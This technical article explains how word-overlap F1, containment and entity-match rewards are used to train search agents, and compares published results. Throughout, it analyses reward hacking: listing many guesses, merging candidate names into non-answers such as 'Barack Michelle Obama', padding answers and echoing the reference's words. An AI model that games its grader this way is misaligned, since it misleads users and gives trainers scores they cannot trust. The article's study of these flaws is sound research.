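# Partial-credit rewards for answers: word-overlap F1 and entity matching in training question-answering and search agents

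## How is an answer turned into a reward?

A question-answering model takes a question in ordinary language and returns a short answer. Reinforcement learning is a common way to train such a model. The model attempts a question, and a program compares its answer with a *reference answer*, which is the answer that the dataset treats as correct (many papers call it the "gold answer"). The program then outputs a number, the *reward*, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. The comparison can be all or nothing, so that only an answer identical to the reference gets a reward above zero. It can also give *partial credit*, which is a reward above zero for an answer that is not fully correct, usually in proportion to the words or names it shares with the reference.

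Partial credit provides a training signal when none of the model's attempts is fully correct. However, the model may learn to increase its overlap with the reference answer without getting any better at answering the question.

### One training step

Much of the recent work concerns *search agents*, language models that issue search queries over several turns and then give an answer. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that several later systems adopted. The prompt tells the model to reason first, and to write a query between two search tags whenever it lacks knowledge it needs. When the model writes the closing tag, the surrounding program pauses it, runs the query and adds the top results to the text. The model reasons about the results, then either searches again or writes its final answer between two answer tags. A cap on the number of actions stops an agent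 that never answers. One complete attempt, from the first token (a word or piece of a word) to the final answer, is called a *rollout*.

In the simplest setup, the scoring program reads only the text between the answer tags, so an agent that runs five sensible searches and then names the wrong person gets the same reward as one that guesses that person without searching.

The usual training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same question *n* times, and each attempt, or rollout, *i* receives a reward *r<sub>i</sub>*. GRPO then computes each rollout's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

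$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

A positive advantage makes every token the model wrote in that rollout more likely, and a negative one makes them all less likely. The update skips the pasted search results because the model did not write them.

A rollout's advantage therefore depends on how its reward compares with those of the other rollouts for the same question. Suppose the reference is "Barack Obama" and four rollouts end in "Barack Obama", "Obama", "Michelle Obama" and "Joe Biden". An all-or-nothing reward gives 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the advantages are +1.73 for the full name and −0.58 for each of the others. Token F1, the word-overlap score defined below, gives 1, 0.67, 0.5 and 0, with advantages of +1.27, +0.35, −0.12 and −1.50. With F1, "Obama" gains probability and "Michelle Obama" loses very little.

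If all four answers in a group are wrong, such as "Michelle Obama", "Joe Biden", "Bill Clinton" and "George Bush", the all-or-nothing reward gives each one zero, so there is no difference to learn from. Token F1 gives them 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, and "Michelle Obama" gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as the correct answer in the previous example. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so half credit reinforces an answer as strongly as full credit would when every other answer scores zero.

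### The scores and their formulas

Most of these scores begin by *normalising* the answer and the reference. The standard method, from the official scoring script for the SQuAD reading benchmark (hosted on Hugging Face), is to convert the text to lower case, delete punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and reduce repeated spaces to one. Below, *a* is the normalised answer, *g* is a normalised reference, and *G* is the list of references for the question.

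**Exact match** (EM) is 1 if the answer equals some reference and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{EM} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a = g \text{ for some } g \in G\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

**Containment match**, which papers call cover exact match, is more generous. The reference only has to turn up somewhere inside the answer:

$$\text{Containment} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } g \text{ appears inside } a \text{ for some } g \in G\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

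A careless implementation that compares raw characters will find "paris" in "comparison".

**Token F1** treats the answer and the reference as bags of words, ignoring order. Let *c* be the number of words they share, counting a repeated word only as often as it occurs in both. *Precision* is the share of the answer's words that are in the reference, *P = c/|a|*, and *recall* is the share of the reference's words that are in the answer, *R = c/|g|*, where the bars stand for a count of words. F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower of the two:

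$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2c}{|a|+|g|}$$

With no shared words the score is 0. With several references, the script scores the answer against each and keeps the best result.

**Answer-set F1** applies the same arithmetic to whole answers. If the agent lists *k* answers and *m* of them match a reference exactly, then

$$\text{Answer-set } F_1 = \frac{2m}{k+|G|}$$

where *|G|* is the number of references. *A²Search* (2025), which deals with ambiguous questions that have more than one valid answer, uses this score as its reward. The list of references changes its meaning here. In SQuAD the references are alternative ways of giving one answer, and any of them will do; for answer-set F1 the agent should produce all of them.

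**Entity match rate** applies to the agent's reasoning, where the other scores apply to the final answer. It comes from Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision*, who train on machine-made questions. The process that writes such a question hides known entities behind descriptions, so the trainers can keep a list of what the agent ought to come across. Their example asks for the director of the 1997 film starring the actor who won an Academy Award for *The Revenant*. The entities on the way are Leonardo DiCaprio and *Titanic*. For rollout *i*,

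$$\gamma_i = \frac{\text{entities named in the reasoning of rollout } i}{\text{entities on the list}}, \qquad \hat\gamma_i = \frac{\gamma_i}{\max_j \gamma_j}$$

and an entity counts only if its full name appears word for word. A rollout with a correct final answer earns 1. A rollout with a wrong one earns *α* times the normalised rate, with *α* a constant between 0 and 1. Format errors and overlong rollouts earn 0. The second division makes the credit relative to the group: an agent that names one entity out of ten still collects the whole of *α* if no sibling named more.

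The table shows the same answers scored in all five ways. Semicolons separate the items of a list. The last column uses the answer in place of the agent's reasoning and the references as the entities to find, and it omits the division by the group's best score, so that it can be compared with the other columns.

| Reference | Answer | Exact match | Containment | Token F1 | Answer-set F1 | Entity match rate |
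|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Paris | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paris | Paris, France | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Paris | Paris; London | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Barack Obama | Obama | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Barack Obama | Michelle Obama | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 19 October 1512 | October 19, 1512 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 19 October 1512 | 18 October 1512 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
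| Belgium; Netherlands; Luxembourg | Belgium | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Belgium; Netherlands; Luxembourg | Belgium; Netherlands; Luxembourg | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Four answers get a token F1 of 0.67: a correct answer with the country added, an answer that hedges by naming two capitals, a correct surname, and a date with the wrong day. The wrong date gets this score because F1 measures shared words, and two of its three words match the correct date. Word overlap also doesn't always give credit to a correct answer written in another form. For example, "1512-10-19" scores zero throughout because deleting the hyphens turns it into a single number.

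As the Benelux rows show, if a scorer wrongly treats the listed references as alternative answers, exact match gives full marks for naming one of the three countries and none for naming all three.

### From a test score to a training reward

Token F1 became a standard score for question answering through *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a reading test for which crowdworkers wrote more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages and marked each answer in the passage. The paper reported both exact match and token F1, and its human scores show why. When one person's answer was scored against the others', people got 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1 on the test set. Most of the mismatches came from inessential phrases. If one person marks "monsoon trough" and another marks "movement of the monsoon trough", the exact-match score is 0 and the F1 score is 0.67.

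Word-overlap F1 was a sensible test score for SQuAD. Some undeserved credit is tolerable in an average over thousands of questions, and a SQuAD system had little room to exploit the metric because it had to pick one continuous stretch of the passage and could not combine candidates from different places. Rajpurkar and colleagues also trained their own model by likelihood and computed F1 only afterwards. A search agent, however, can write any text, and reinforcement learning optimizes the score directly.

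F1 became the main metric for SQuAD. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) tracks the best F1 on SQuAD from 67.75 in August 2016 to September 2018, when it passed a human level that the report puts at 91.22. The definition has hardly changed since. *BOS Summary* (2026) still reports the same normalisation, precision, recall and F1 on QuAC, a benchmark of questions asked in conversation.

The move into training for search agents was well under way by the spring of 2025, and two early recipes went different ways. Jin and colleagues rewarded exact match and nothing else. They left out any bonus for correct formatting, because the model already kept to the format, and they avoided a learned reward model, partly for its cost and partly because large-scale reinforcement learning is sensitive to the form of the reward. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReSearch*, used token F1. (The survey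 by Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025), *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, lists ReSearch under F1 in a table and under exact match in its running text. The formula in Chen and colleagues' own paper is F1.)

Some training recipes still use exact match. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) first trains the agent to retrieve text that contains a reference answer, then switches to exact match on the final answer. But many recipes from 2025 and 2026 use token F1 as the reward, and they differ mainly in what they add to it.

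Some reward functions give a well-formed answer a small reward even if it shares no word with the reference. Chen and colleagues set this reward at 0.1, as does *MemSearcher* (2025). This can reward a wrong answer more than one that includes the right word. If the reference is one word, a twenty-word answer that includes it has an F1 of 2/21, or 0.095, which is slightly below 0.1.

Other rewards combine F1 with format checks or bonuses. In *StepSearch* (2025), the F1 reward drops to zero if the format is wrong. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, multiply F1 by a format score of 0 or 1, a design they credit to prior work. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging*, add two bonuses of 0.1, one for issuing several queries at a time and one for notes that contain the reference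 answer. They describe these as bonuses for correct answers, but their formula only requires F1 to be above zero, so a wrong answer that shares a word with the reference can also earn them.

Token F1 is now close to a default. AgentFly, a software library for training agents, includes it as a ready-made reward function. Its worked example compares the answer "Paris is the capital" with the reference "Paris", which gives a score of 0.5 under SQuAD normalisation.

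*ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) chose F1 because exact match led to reward hacking in preliminary runs (raising the reward without doing better at the task it was meant to measure). The model wrote very long answers to improve its chance of including the right one. But such answers earn nothing under exact match as defined above. The behaviour fits a containment check much better, so the preliminary runs may have used one. Sun and colleagues also retrained Search-R1 with an F1 reward for a fair comparison, so an agent listed as "Search-R1" in a results table may not have been trained on exact match. The test metric can also differ from the training reward. Sun and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both train on F1 and report exact match.

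### Why pay for an answer that is not right?

One reason to give partial credit is that some wrong answers come closer than others. If an agent correctly identifies DiCaprio and *Titanic* but then names the wrong director, exact match gives it the same score as an agent that misread the question. To check whether this kind of partial progress is associated with success, Zhao and colleagues ran an existing search agent eight times on each of a sample of synthetic questions and compared the correct and incorrect rollouts. The correct rollouts had a higher average entity match rate on 1,939 questions and a lower one on 487. Some of this gap is expected, since an agent can hardly reach the final answer without finding the intermediate facts.

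GRPO makes the problem worse by giving every token in a rollout the same advantage, so good searches become less likely along with the bad answer that followed them. To estimate how often this happens, Wu and colleagues counted a penalised search step as probably sound if all the documents it retrieved also appeared in successful rollouts for the same question. For one 7-billion-parameter model training on token F1, 44% of the penalised steps met that test. Rewarding word overlap in the final answer does little for an agent that searched well but then gave a name that shares no word with the reference. Credit for entities in the reasoning is meant to address this.

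The other reason for partial credit is that exact match rejects correct answers that are worded differently. Chen and colleagues call it "too strict" for their setting and also had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the answers. Their 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned agent scored 43.5% on exact match and 63.6% with the judge on HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one article. On the harder MuSiQue, it scored 22.3% and 33.4%. If the judge is roughly right, an exact-match reward would have given zero to about a third of the good answers on both benchmarks. *R-Search* (2025) uses token F1 as a "moderately strict" compromise. This only partly solves the wording problem, because token F1 measures shared words rather than meaning. If the correct answer is "New York City", "NYC" still earns nothing, while "New York Times" earns 0.67.

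## Which answer earns the most when the agent is unsure?

Suppose a search agent has finished its queries and has three candidate names left, exactly one of which is the reference answer. It gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It can answer with one name, two names or all three. The *expected reward* of each option is its average reward over the three possible reference answers, weighted by their probabilities. To maximize reward on average, the agent should pick the option with the highest expected reward, and which option that is depends heavily on the scoring rule.

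### One correct answer, several candidates

*Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification* (Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues, 2019) works out this choice for classifiers that may return several labels at once. Under the scoring rules it considers, a list of *k* labels scores *g(k)* if it includes the correct one and zero otherwise. The expected reward is therefore *g(k)* times the total probability of the listed labels. For any given length *k*, the best list is the *k* most likely labels, so with three candidates there are only three lists to compare.

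| Answer | Exact match | Containment, or recall alone | Precision alone | Answer-set F1 | *A²Search* reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| First two | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| All three | 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Under exact match, the agent should name only the most likely candidate. It should never decline to answer, because "I don't know" earns 0 and a guess might earn 1. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that abstaining is never the best choice whenever graders give only 0 or 1 and always give 0 for abstaining.

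Rewarding containment has the opposite effect. Adding another candidate can only raise the chance that the reference appears somewhere in the answer, so the agent earns the most by listing every candidate it can think of, up to any length limit the trainers set. The same is true of rewarding recall alone, where *g(k)* is 1 for every length.

A reward based on precision alone divides the credit by the length of the list, so *g(k)* = 1/*k*. Adding a less likely candidate always lowers the expected reward, and adding an equally likely one leaves it unchanged. Mortier and colleagues give the example of ten candidates with a probability of 0.1 each. Naming one of them and naming all ten both earn 0.1 on average, which they consider a defect, since the full list is certain to include the correct answer.

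Answer-set F1 lies between precision and recall. With one reference answer, *g(k)* = 2/(*k* + 1), so a correct answer earns 1 on its own, 0.67 in a list of two and 0.5 in a list of three. In the example above, the agent does best by naming two candidates, which gives an expected reward of 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.533. This is only slightly more than it would get by naming one, but the gap grows as the agent becomes less certain. With Mortier and colleagues' ten equally likely candidates, naming one earns 0.10 on average and naming all ten earns 0.18.

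Small changes to the reward can greatly change which answer earns the most. *A²Search* trains on a softened version of answer-set F1. A well-formed answer with no hits gets 0.1, and one with at least one hit gets 1 − 0.4(1 − F1), which never falls below 0.6 however long the list is. Listing all three candidates now earns the most, as the last column of the table shows. Even a fairly confident agent gains slightly by hedging. If it has two candidates, with probabilities 0.85 and 0.15, naming the first earns 0.865 on average and naming both earns 0.867. Under plain answer-set F1, the same agent would earn 0.85 for one name and 0.67 for two. The softer penalty makes more sense for questions with several valid answers, but it also applies when there is only one.

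### The half-of-F1 rule

The choice under answer-set F1 comes down to a simple test, which also works when the question has several reference answers. Let *m* be the number of reference answers, and assume for now that the agent knows it. The agent has listed *k* candidates whose probabilities sum to *S*. On average *S* of them are correct, so

$$E[F_1] = \frac{2S}{k+m}$$

Adding one more candidate, with probability *p*, changes this to 2(*S* + *p*)/(*k* + *m* + 1). The new value is higher when

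$$\frac{S+p}{k+m+1} > \frac{S}{k+m} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{S}{k+m} = \frac{E[F_1]}{2}$$

So adding a candidate raises the expected F1 exactly when its probability is more than half the current expected F1. In the example with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first candidate alone has an expected F1 of 0.50. The second candidate's probability of 0.3 is above half of that, 0.25, so adding it raises the expected F1 to 0.533. The third candidate's probability of 0.2 is below the new threshold of 0.267, so adding it would lower the expected F1.

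An agent that goes through the candidates from most to least likely can stop at the first one that fails the test. Mortier and colleagues prove that, for this kind of score, the expected reward never recovers once it starts to fall. *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure Maximizers* (Waegeman, Dembczyński and colleagues, 2013) gives the single-answer version of the rule and credits it to earlier work by del Coz and colleagues.

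Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove the corresponding result for a classifier that marks items as positive or negative. If its probabilities are accurate, the cut-off that maximizes F1 is half the best F1 it can achieve. F1 can't exceed 1, so the cut-off can't exceed 0.5, and an agent that maximizes F1 will often include answers it thinks are probably wrong.

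Even an agent that knows a good deal can earn the most by listing more answers than the question has. Take a question with three reference answers and six candidates, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. Listing the first three candidates gives an expected F1 of 0.733. The fourth is more likely wrong than right, but adding it raises the expected F1 to 0.743 because its probability is more than half of 0.733. Adding a fifth would lower the expected F1 to 0.70, so the best list has four entries.

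The cut-off also depends on the agent's other candidates. Lipton and colleagues describe an item with a probability of 0.1. If it is the most likely item in its batch, the classifier should mark it positive. If it sits in a large batch where every other item has a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is close to 0.67 and the cut-off is about 0.33, so the classifier should leave it out. Lipton and colleagues also prove that a classifier that can't tell its items apart, and gives them all the same probability, maximizes expected F1 by marking everything positive. This means a question-answering agent should give its longest list when it has learned the least from its searches.

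The same arithmetic determines when a model should say "I don't know" on some benchmarks. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) scores models on 1,000 short factual questions by the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. This equals twice the number of correct answers, divided by the number of questions plus the number of attempts. Attempting another question therefore raises the score if the chance of being right is more than half the current score. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.6%, so it would gain by guessing whenever its guess had more than about a 28% chance of being right.

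### When the number of answers is unknown

The half-of-F1 rule is only an approximation when the agent doesn't know how many answers the dataset lists, and it rarely does. A candidate may be correct mostly when there are many correct answers, and each one then adds less to the score.

Suppose an agent is certain of answer A and gives answer B a probability of 0.45. If B is correct, the references are A and B. Otherwise A is the only reference. Naming A alone earns 1 when B is wrong and 0.67 when B is right, for an average of 0.85. Naming both earns 0.67 when B is wrong and 1 when B is right, for an average of 0.817. Naming A alone is therefore better, even though the rule would add B because 0.45 is more than half of 0.85. In this case, adding B raises the average reward only if its probability is above 0.5.

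The exact solution by Waegeman and colleagues accounts for this. For each possible list length *k*, every candidate gets a weight, which is the sum over all possible reference counts *s* of

$$\frac{2\,P(\text{candidate correct and } s \text{ references})}{s+k}$$

For each answer length *k*, the agent adds up the *k* largest candidate weights to get the expected F1. It then picks the length with the highest expected F1. This requires the joint probability that a given candidate is correct and that there are a given number of references, but not the probability of every possible combination of answers.

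Dependence between the candidates matters only when the number of correct answers, *m*, varies. If *m* is fixed, the expected number of hits is the sum of the individual probabilities whether or not the candidates tend to be right together, so the simple formula is still exact. If *m* varies, the individual probabilities are not enough to determine the best response. Waegeman and colleagues give two situations in which four candidates have the same probabilities, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. In the first, exactly one candidate is correct, and the agent should name the first candidate. In the second, there is no correct answer half of the time, and otherwise the first candidate is correct along with one of the others. The best response is then an empty list, provided the scorer gives full marks for an empty list when there is nothing to find.

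A candidate that is more likely to be correct can still earn less. In another of their examples, the reference is A alone with probability 0.39. With probability 0.40, it is one of two lists of six answers, both of which include B. Naming only A earns 0.39 on average, while naming only B earns 0.11, because naming one of six correct answers has an F1 of only about 0.29.

Under exact match on a whole list, the best choice is yet another answer, the single most probable complete list, even if that list is improbable and overlaps very little with the alternatives. Waegeman and colleagues give a formula for the worst-case loss in F1 from this choice, which is up to 0.49 with three possible items and 0.87 with ten. These worst cases use contrived distributions, and they report low losses in some of their own small examples. But training an agent on exact match and then reporting F1, or the reverse,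 can teach it to give answers that aren't the best ones under the reported metric.

### Hedging inside a name

With token F1 the agent can hedge without writing a list. Suppose it has narrowed the answer down to "Barack Obama", with probability *p*, or "Michelle Obama". If it names Barack Obama, it earns 1 when it is right and 0.5 when it is wrong, since the surname matches either way. Its expected reward is 0.5 + 0.5*p*. If it writes "Barack Michelle Obama", two of its three words match whichever person is correct, and it earns 0.8 for certain. Merging the names pays when

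$$0.8 > 0.5 + 0.5p \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < 0.6$$

This assumes that Barack Obama is the likelier of the two. The half-of-F1 rule gives the same threshold when applied to words. Both references have two words, so *m* is 2. "Obama" is certain to match, so it goes in first. Adding "Barack" brings the expected F1 to 0.5 + 0.5*p*. "Michelle" has a probability of 1 − *p*, which is more than half the current score when *p* is below 0.6.

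The merged name isn't a person, and nobody who asked the question would accept it. Yet it earns more than any of the readable ways to express the same doubt:

| Answer | Reference "Barack Obama" | Reference "Michelle Obama" | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Michelle Obama | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Barack Obama | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Obama | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Barack or Michelle Obama | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
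| Barack Obama or Michelle Obama | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The clearest answer, in the last row, scores lowest. It repeats the surname and adds the word "or", and both lower its precision. The penalty for repetition depends on the implementation. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) defines token F1 over sets of distinct words, so the second "Obama" doesn't lower the score and the last row rises to 0.67, which is still below the merged name's 0.80.

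The gain from merging candidate answers depends on how many words they share. For two candidates of equal length with a share *σ* of their words in common, merging earns more than guessing the more likely one when that candidate's probability is below (2 − *σ*)/(3 − *σ*). This threshold is 0.67 if they share no words, as with "Paris" and "London", and falls towards 0.5 as the overlap grows. The gain also shrinks as the overlap grows. When both candidates are equally likely, "Paris London" earns 0.17 more than a guess, while "Barack Michelle Obama" earns only 0.05 more, because a guess with the wrong first name still gets half credit.

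An agent can also earn most of the credit by repeating words from the reference without committing to an answer. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from SQuAD where token F1 disagrees with human judgement. One question asks about the believed relationship between two classes of computational problems, and the reference answer is "NP is not equal to co-NP". The wrong answer "P is not equal to NP" scores 0.84. Under the standard normalisation, "is not equal to" would score 0.80, even though it names neither class.

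Extra words reduce the reward more when the reference is short, such as a year or a surname, than when it is a long title or a phrase. An answer that contains a whole reference of *n* words plus *e* extra words scores 2*n*/(2*n* + *e*). One extra word therefore reduces the reward by a third if the reference has one word, by a fifth if it has two and by about 5% if it has ten.

When the candidates differ in length, a merged answer scores higher if the longer one is correct. "Lima Buenos Aires" scores 0.5 if the reference is "Lima" and 0.8 if it is "Buenos Aires". An agent choosing between the two cities gets the highest expected score by merging them when the probability of Lima is between about 0.29 and 0.62. It should therefore merge them if it is 70% sure of Buenos Aires, but answer only "Lima" if it is 70% sure of Lima.

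### Hedging that a user would want

Naming two candidates can be a legitimate answer. Mortier et al. motivate this with a doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis and gives a short list of diseases, which helps colleagues decide what to investigate next. *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (2012) compares two imaginary doctors who can't tell which of two diseases a patient has. One picks between them at random and the other always names both. If a pair that includes the right disease scores 0.5, both doctors average 0.5 per visit. A risk-averse hospital manager should still prefer the second doctor, whose score doesn't vary. The paper therefore uses a scale from earlier work that gives such a pair between 0.65 and 0.8.

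When a question has one answer and the agent is torn between two candidates, answer-set F1 gives 0.67 for submitting both if one is correct, which is within that range. It therefore rewards hedging about as much as a mildly cautious user might want, so it is hard to call submitting both answers reward hacking.

However, the right value varies between users and tasks, and F1 fixes it in advance. Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026), in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, know of no practical method for measuring it and propose one. They show a user the results of two classifiers, ask which is better, and use the reply to halve the range of possible values. Suppose one classifier gives a single correct label 80% of the time, while the other does so 65% of the time and gives a pair containing the correct label another 20% of the time. A user who finds them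 equally good values such a pair at 0.75 of a single correct label.

They also point out that a user's preference can depend on more than the length of the list. If the correct label is "car", a user may prefer three kinds of vehicle to the pair "car" and "animal", since the longer list is at least coherent. If both classifiers are wrong, a user may prefer the one that gave two labels, because the second label was a sign of uncertainty. Answer-set F1 gives zero to both a wrong pair and a wrong single answer.

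To be useful, a hedge must also show the user that the two names are alternatives, and preferably which is more likely. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trains models to give a fixed number of separately labelled candidates, each with a confidence. One medical example lists tuberculosis at 0.40, pneumonia at 0.30 and bronchitis at 0.30. Because the number of candidates is fixed, the agent can't gain by adding more. The reward counts the correct candidates and subtracts the average squared error of the confidences, so accurate confidences give the highest reward. Token F1, by contrast, penalizes expressions of doubt. "I'm not sure, but probably Barack Obama" scores 0.44 when Barack Obama is correct, while the name alone scores 1.

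Graders that read for meaning can separate these cases if their instructions distinguish them. The original SimpleQA grader, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), allows hedging and guessing as long as the answer fully includes the reference. Haas and colleagues tightened the wording so that an answer may express doubt and mention several candidates but must settle on one, which the grader then judges. "Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" counts as correct for the names of Barack Obama's children. An answer that lists three pairs of names without choosing one counts as not attempted, even if one pair is right. The grader in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) likewise distinguishes between committing to one answer, offering several without choosing, and giving no real answer.

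These rules stop an agent from raising its reward by listing guesses, but they also give no credit for an honest pair of answers that a doctor might find useful. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, is more lenient. It counts ambiguous phrases such as "red or orange" and reduces the reward only when a caption has more than the allowed number, which is higher for longer captions. This is meant to discourage systematic hedging without penalizing occasional, natural uncertainty.

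### Would training find these answers?

These calculations show which answer has the highest expected reward for an agent that knows its own probabilities. There are several reasons a training run might not arrive at that answer.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers the model has produced. If no rollout ends in "Barack Michelle Obama", the 0.8 F1 that answer would earn has no effect on training.

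GRPO also doesn't quite maximize expected reward, because it divides by the standard deviation of each group. Take the agent with candidates at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 again, and suppose its rollouts for each question mix two answers, the first candidate alone and the first two together. The pair earns 0.67 when either of its candidates is correct, while the single name earns 1 when the first is correct and 0 otherwise. The pair therefore scores 0.33 lower on 50% of questions and 0.67 higher on 30%, which gives it the higher average reward. But after the division, the size of the gap no longer matters. Since the pair scores lower more often than it scores higher, training moves the agent towards the single name. By the same reasoning, with only two answers in the group, training would favor the merged Obama name when *p* is below 0.5, rather than below 0.6.

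The agent's probabilities may also be poor. Puri and colleagues tested models on HotpotQA questions after removing one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them. The stated confidence of a model trained only on whether its answer was right was off by 48 percentage points on average. An agent that wrongly gives an answer a 90% probability has no reason to hedge, though a model's stated confidence may differ from whatever governs its choice of answer.

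Training with Puri and colleagues' own method stopped short of the best available behaviour. On these questions, the three candidates included the correct answer less than 30% of the time, so accurate confidences would usually add up to far less than 1. The trained model kept giving confidences that added up to about 1, even though its reward penalised the error. Puri and colleagues attribute this to a strong habit from before the training, which exploration could in principle have overcome but did not.

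*A²Search* offers a similar hint about list length. Adding a second candidate raises the expected reward even when that candidate is only about a sixth as likely as the first, yet the trained 7-billion-parameter model gave an average of 1.51 answers per question.

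## Does word-overlap credit train better search agents than exact match?

Three published comparisons change only the reward, and their results conflict. Those from March 2025 and September 2026 found that token F1 trains a better agent than exact match. The one from February 2026 found the opposite, at least until small penalties were added for not searching and not answering.

### The three comparisons

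The early result is from *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base, an open 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, in two stages. The first stage used 350 questions and rewarded the model only for searching and keeping to the format. The second used 8,148 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar benchmark of multi-step questions, and rewarded the final answer. The second stage was run separately with exact match, containment match and token F1 as the reward, with 16 rollouts per question. The table shows the exact-match scores of the three agents. Bamboogle is a set of 125 two-step questions from outside the training data.

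| Reward in training | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 55.0% | 29.0% | 24.8% | 36.3% |
| Containment match | 53.4% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 50.5% |
| Token F1 | 58.0% | 55.4% | 45.6% | 53.0% |

Song and colleagues themselves average the containment scores, which are 39.7%, 59.5% and 60.6% in the same order. They attribute exact match's low score to its strictness. That explanation doesn't fit the results very well, because strictness should also have hurt the exact-match agent on HotpotQA, where it is only three points behind. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the agent scored 29.0% on both exact match and containment and 30.0% on F1, so its wrong answers shared almost no words with the reference. If it had often found the right answer but worded it differently, its F1 would have been noticeably higher. It seems more likely that the training run went wrong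 on certain kinds of question, and Song and colleagues report only one run per reward.

The rewards also differed in scale. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1 in the exact-match and containment runs, while F1 ranged from 0 to 1. The penalty for a format error was 2 in every run, so it was twice as large in the F1 run relative to the gap between a right and a wrong answer. This may have helped the F1 agent produce usable answers.

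Containment match came within about a point of F1 on Song and colleagues' own average, even though it gives no partial credit. So this experiment supports a more lenient definition of a correct answer at least as much as it supports partial credit. (The agent trained with containment match often wrote long answers with irrelevant material around the correct one.) *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* provides similar evidence, since a reward based on a language model's judgment of an answer's meaning worked better than F1.

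Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, got the opposite result. They rebuilt the Search-R1 setup with the 7- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and trained on HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which compares each rollout with the prediction of a second network, called the critic, instead of with other rollouts for the same question as GRPO does. They took one rollout per question and trained for 600 steps. They prompted the model to search and answer directly, without writing out its reasoning. The scores below are averages over seven benchmarks.

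| Reward in training | 7B, exact match | 7B, token F1 | 3B, exact match | 3B, token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 39.1% | 47.1% | 28.8% | 35.0% |
| Exact match | 42.2% | 49.6% | 29.7% | 35.2% |
| F1 with penalties (F1+) | 42.9% | 52.5% | 32.1% | 40.0% |

The agent trained on F1 came last even when the test metric was F1. Xu and colleagues write that exact-match training wins consistently, which is true of the averages but not of every benchmark. The 7B agent trained on F1 scored higher on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 39.2% to 36.0%. At 3B, the two averages are within a point of each other and practically equal when measured by F1.

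Xu and colleagues partly blame longer answers. Over the first 250 steps, before training became unstable, the mean answer length was 2.85 with the F1 reward and 2.42 with exact match. Ninety percent of answers were no longer than 4 with F1 and 3 with exact match. In Sun and colleagues' preliminary runs, by contrast, exact match was associated with overlong answers.

Most of the gap must come from wrong or missing answers, though, rather than extra words. Adding one word to a correct answer lowers its exact-match score from 1 to 0 but lowers its F1 by at most a third of a point. If extra words had caused the 3.1-point deficit on exact match, the deficit on F1 should have been about one point, but it was 2.5.

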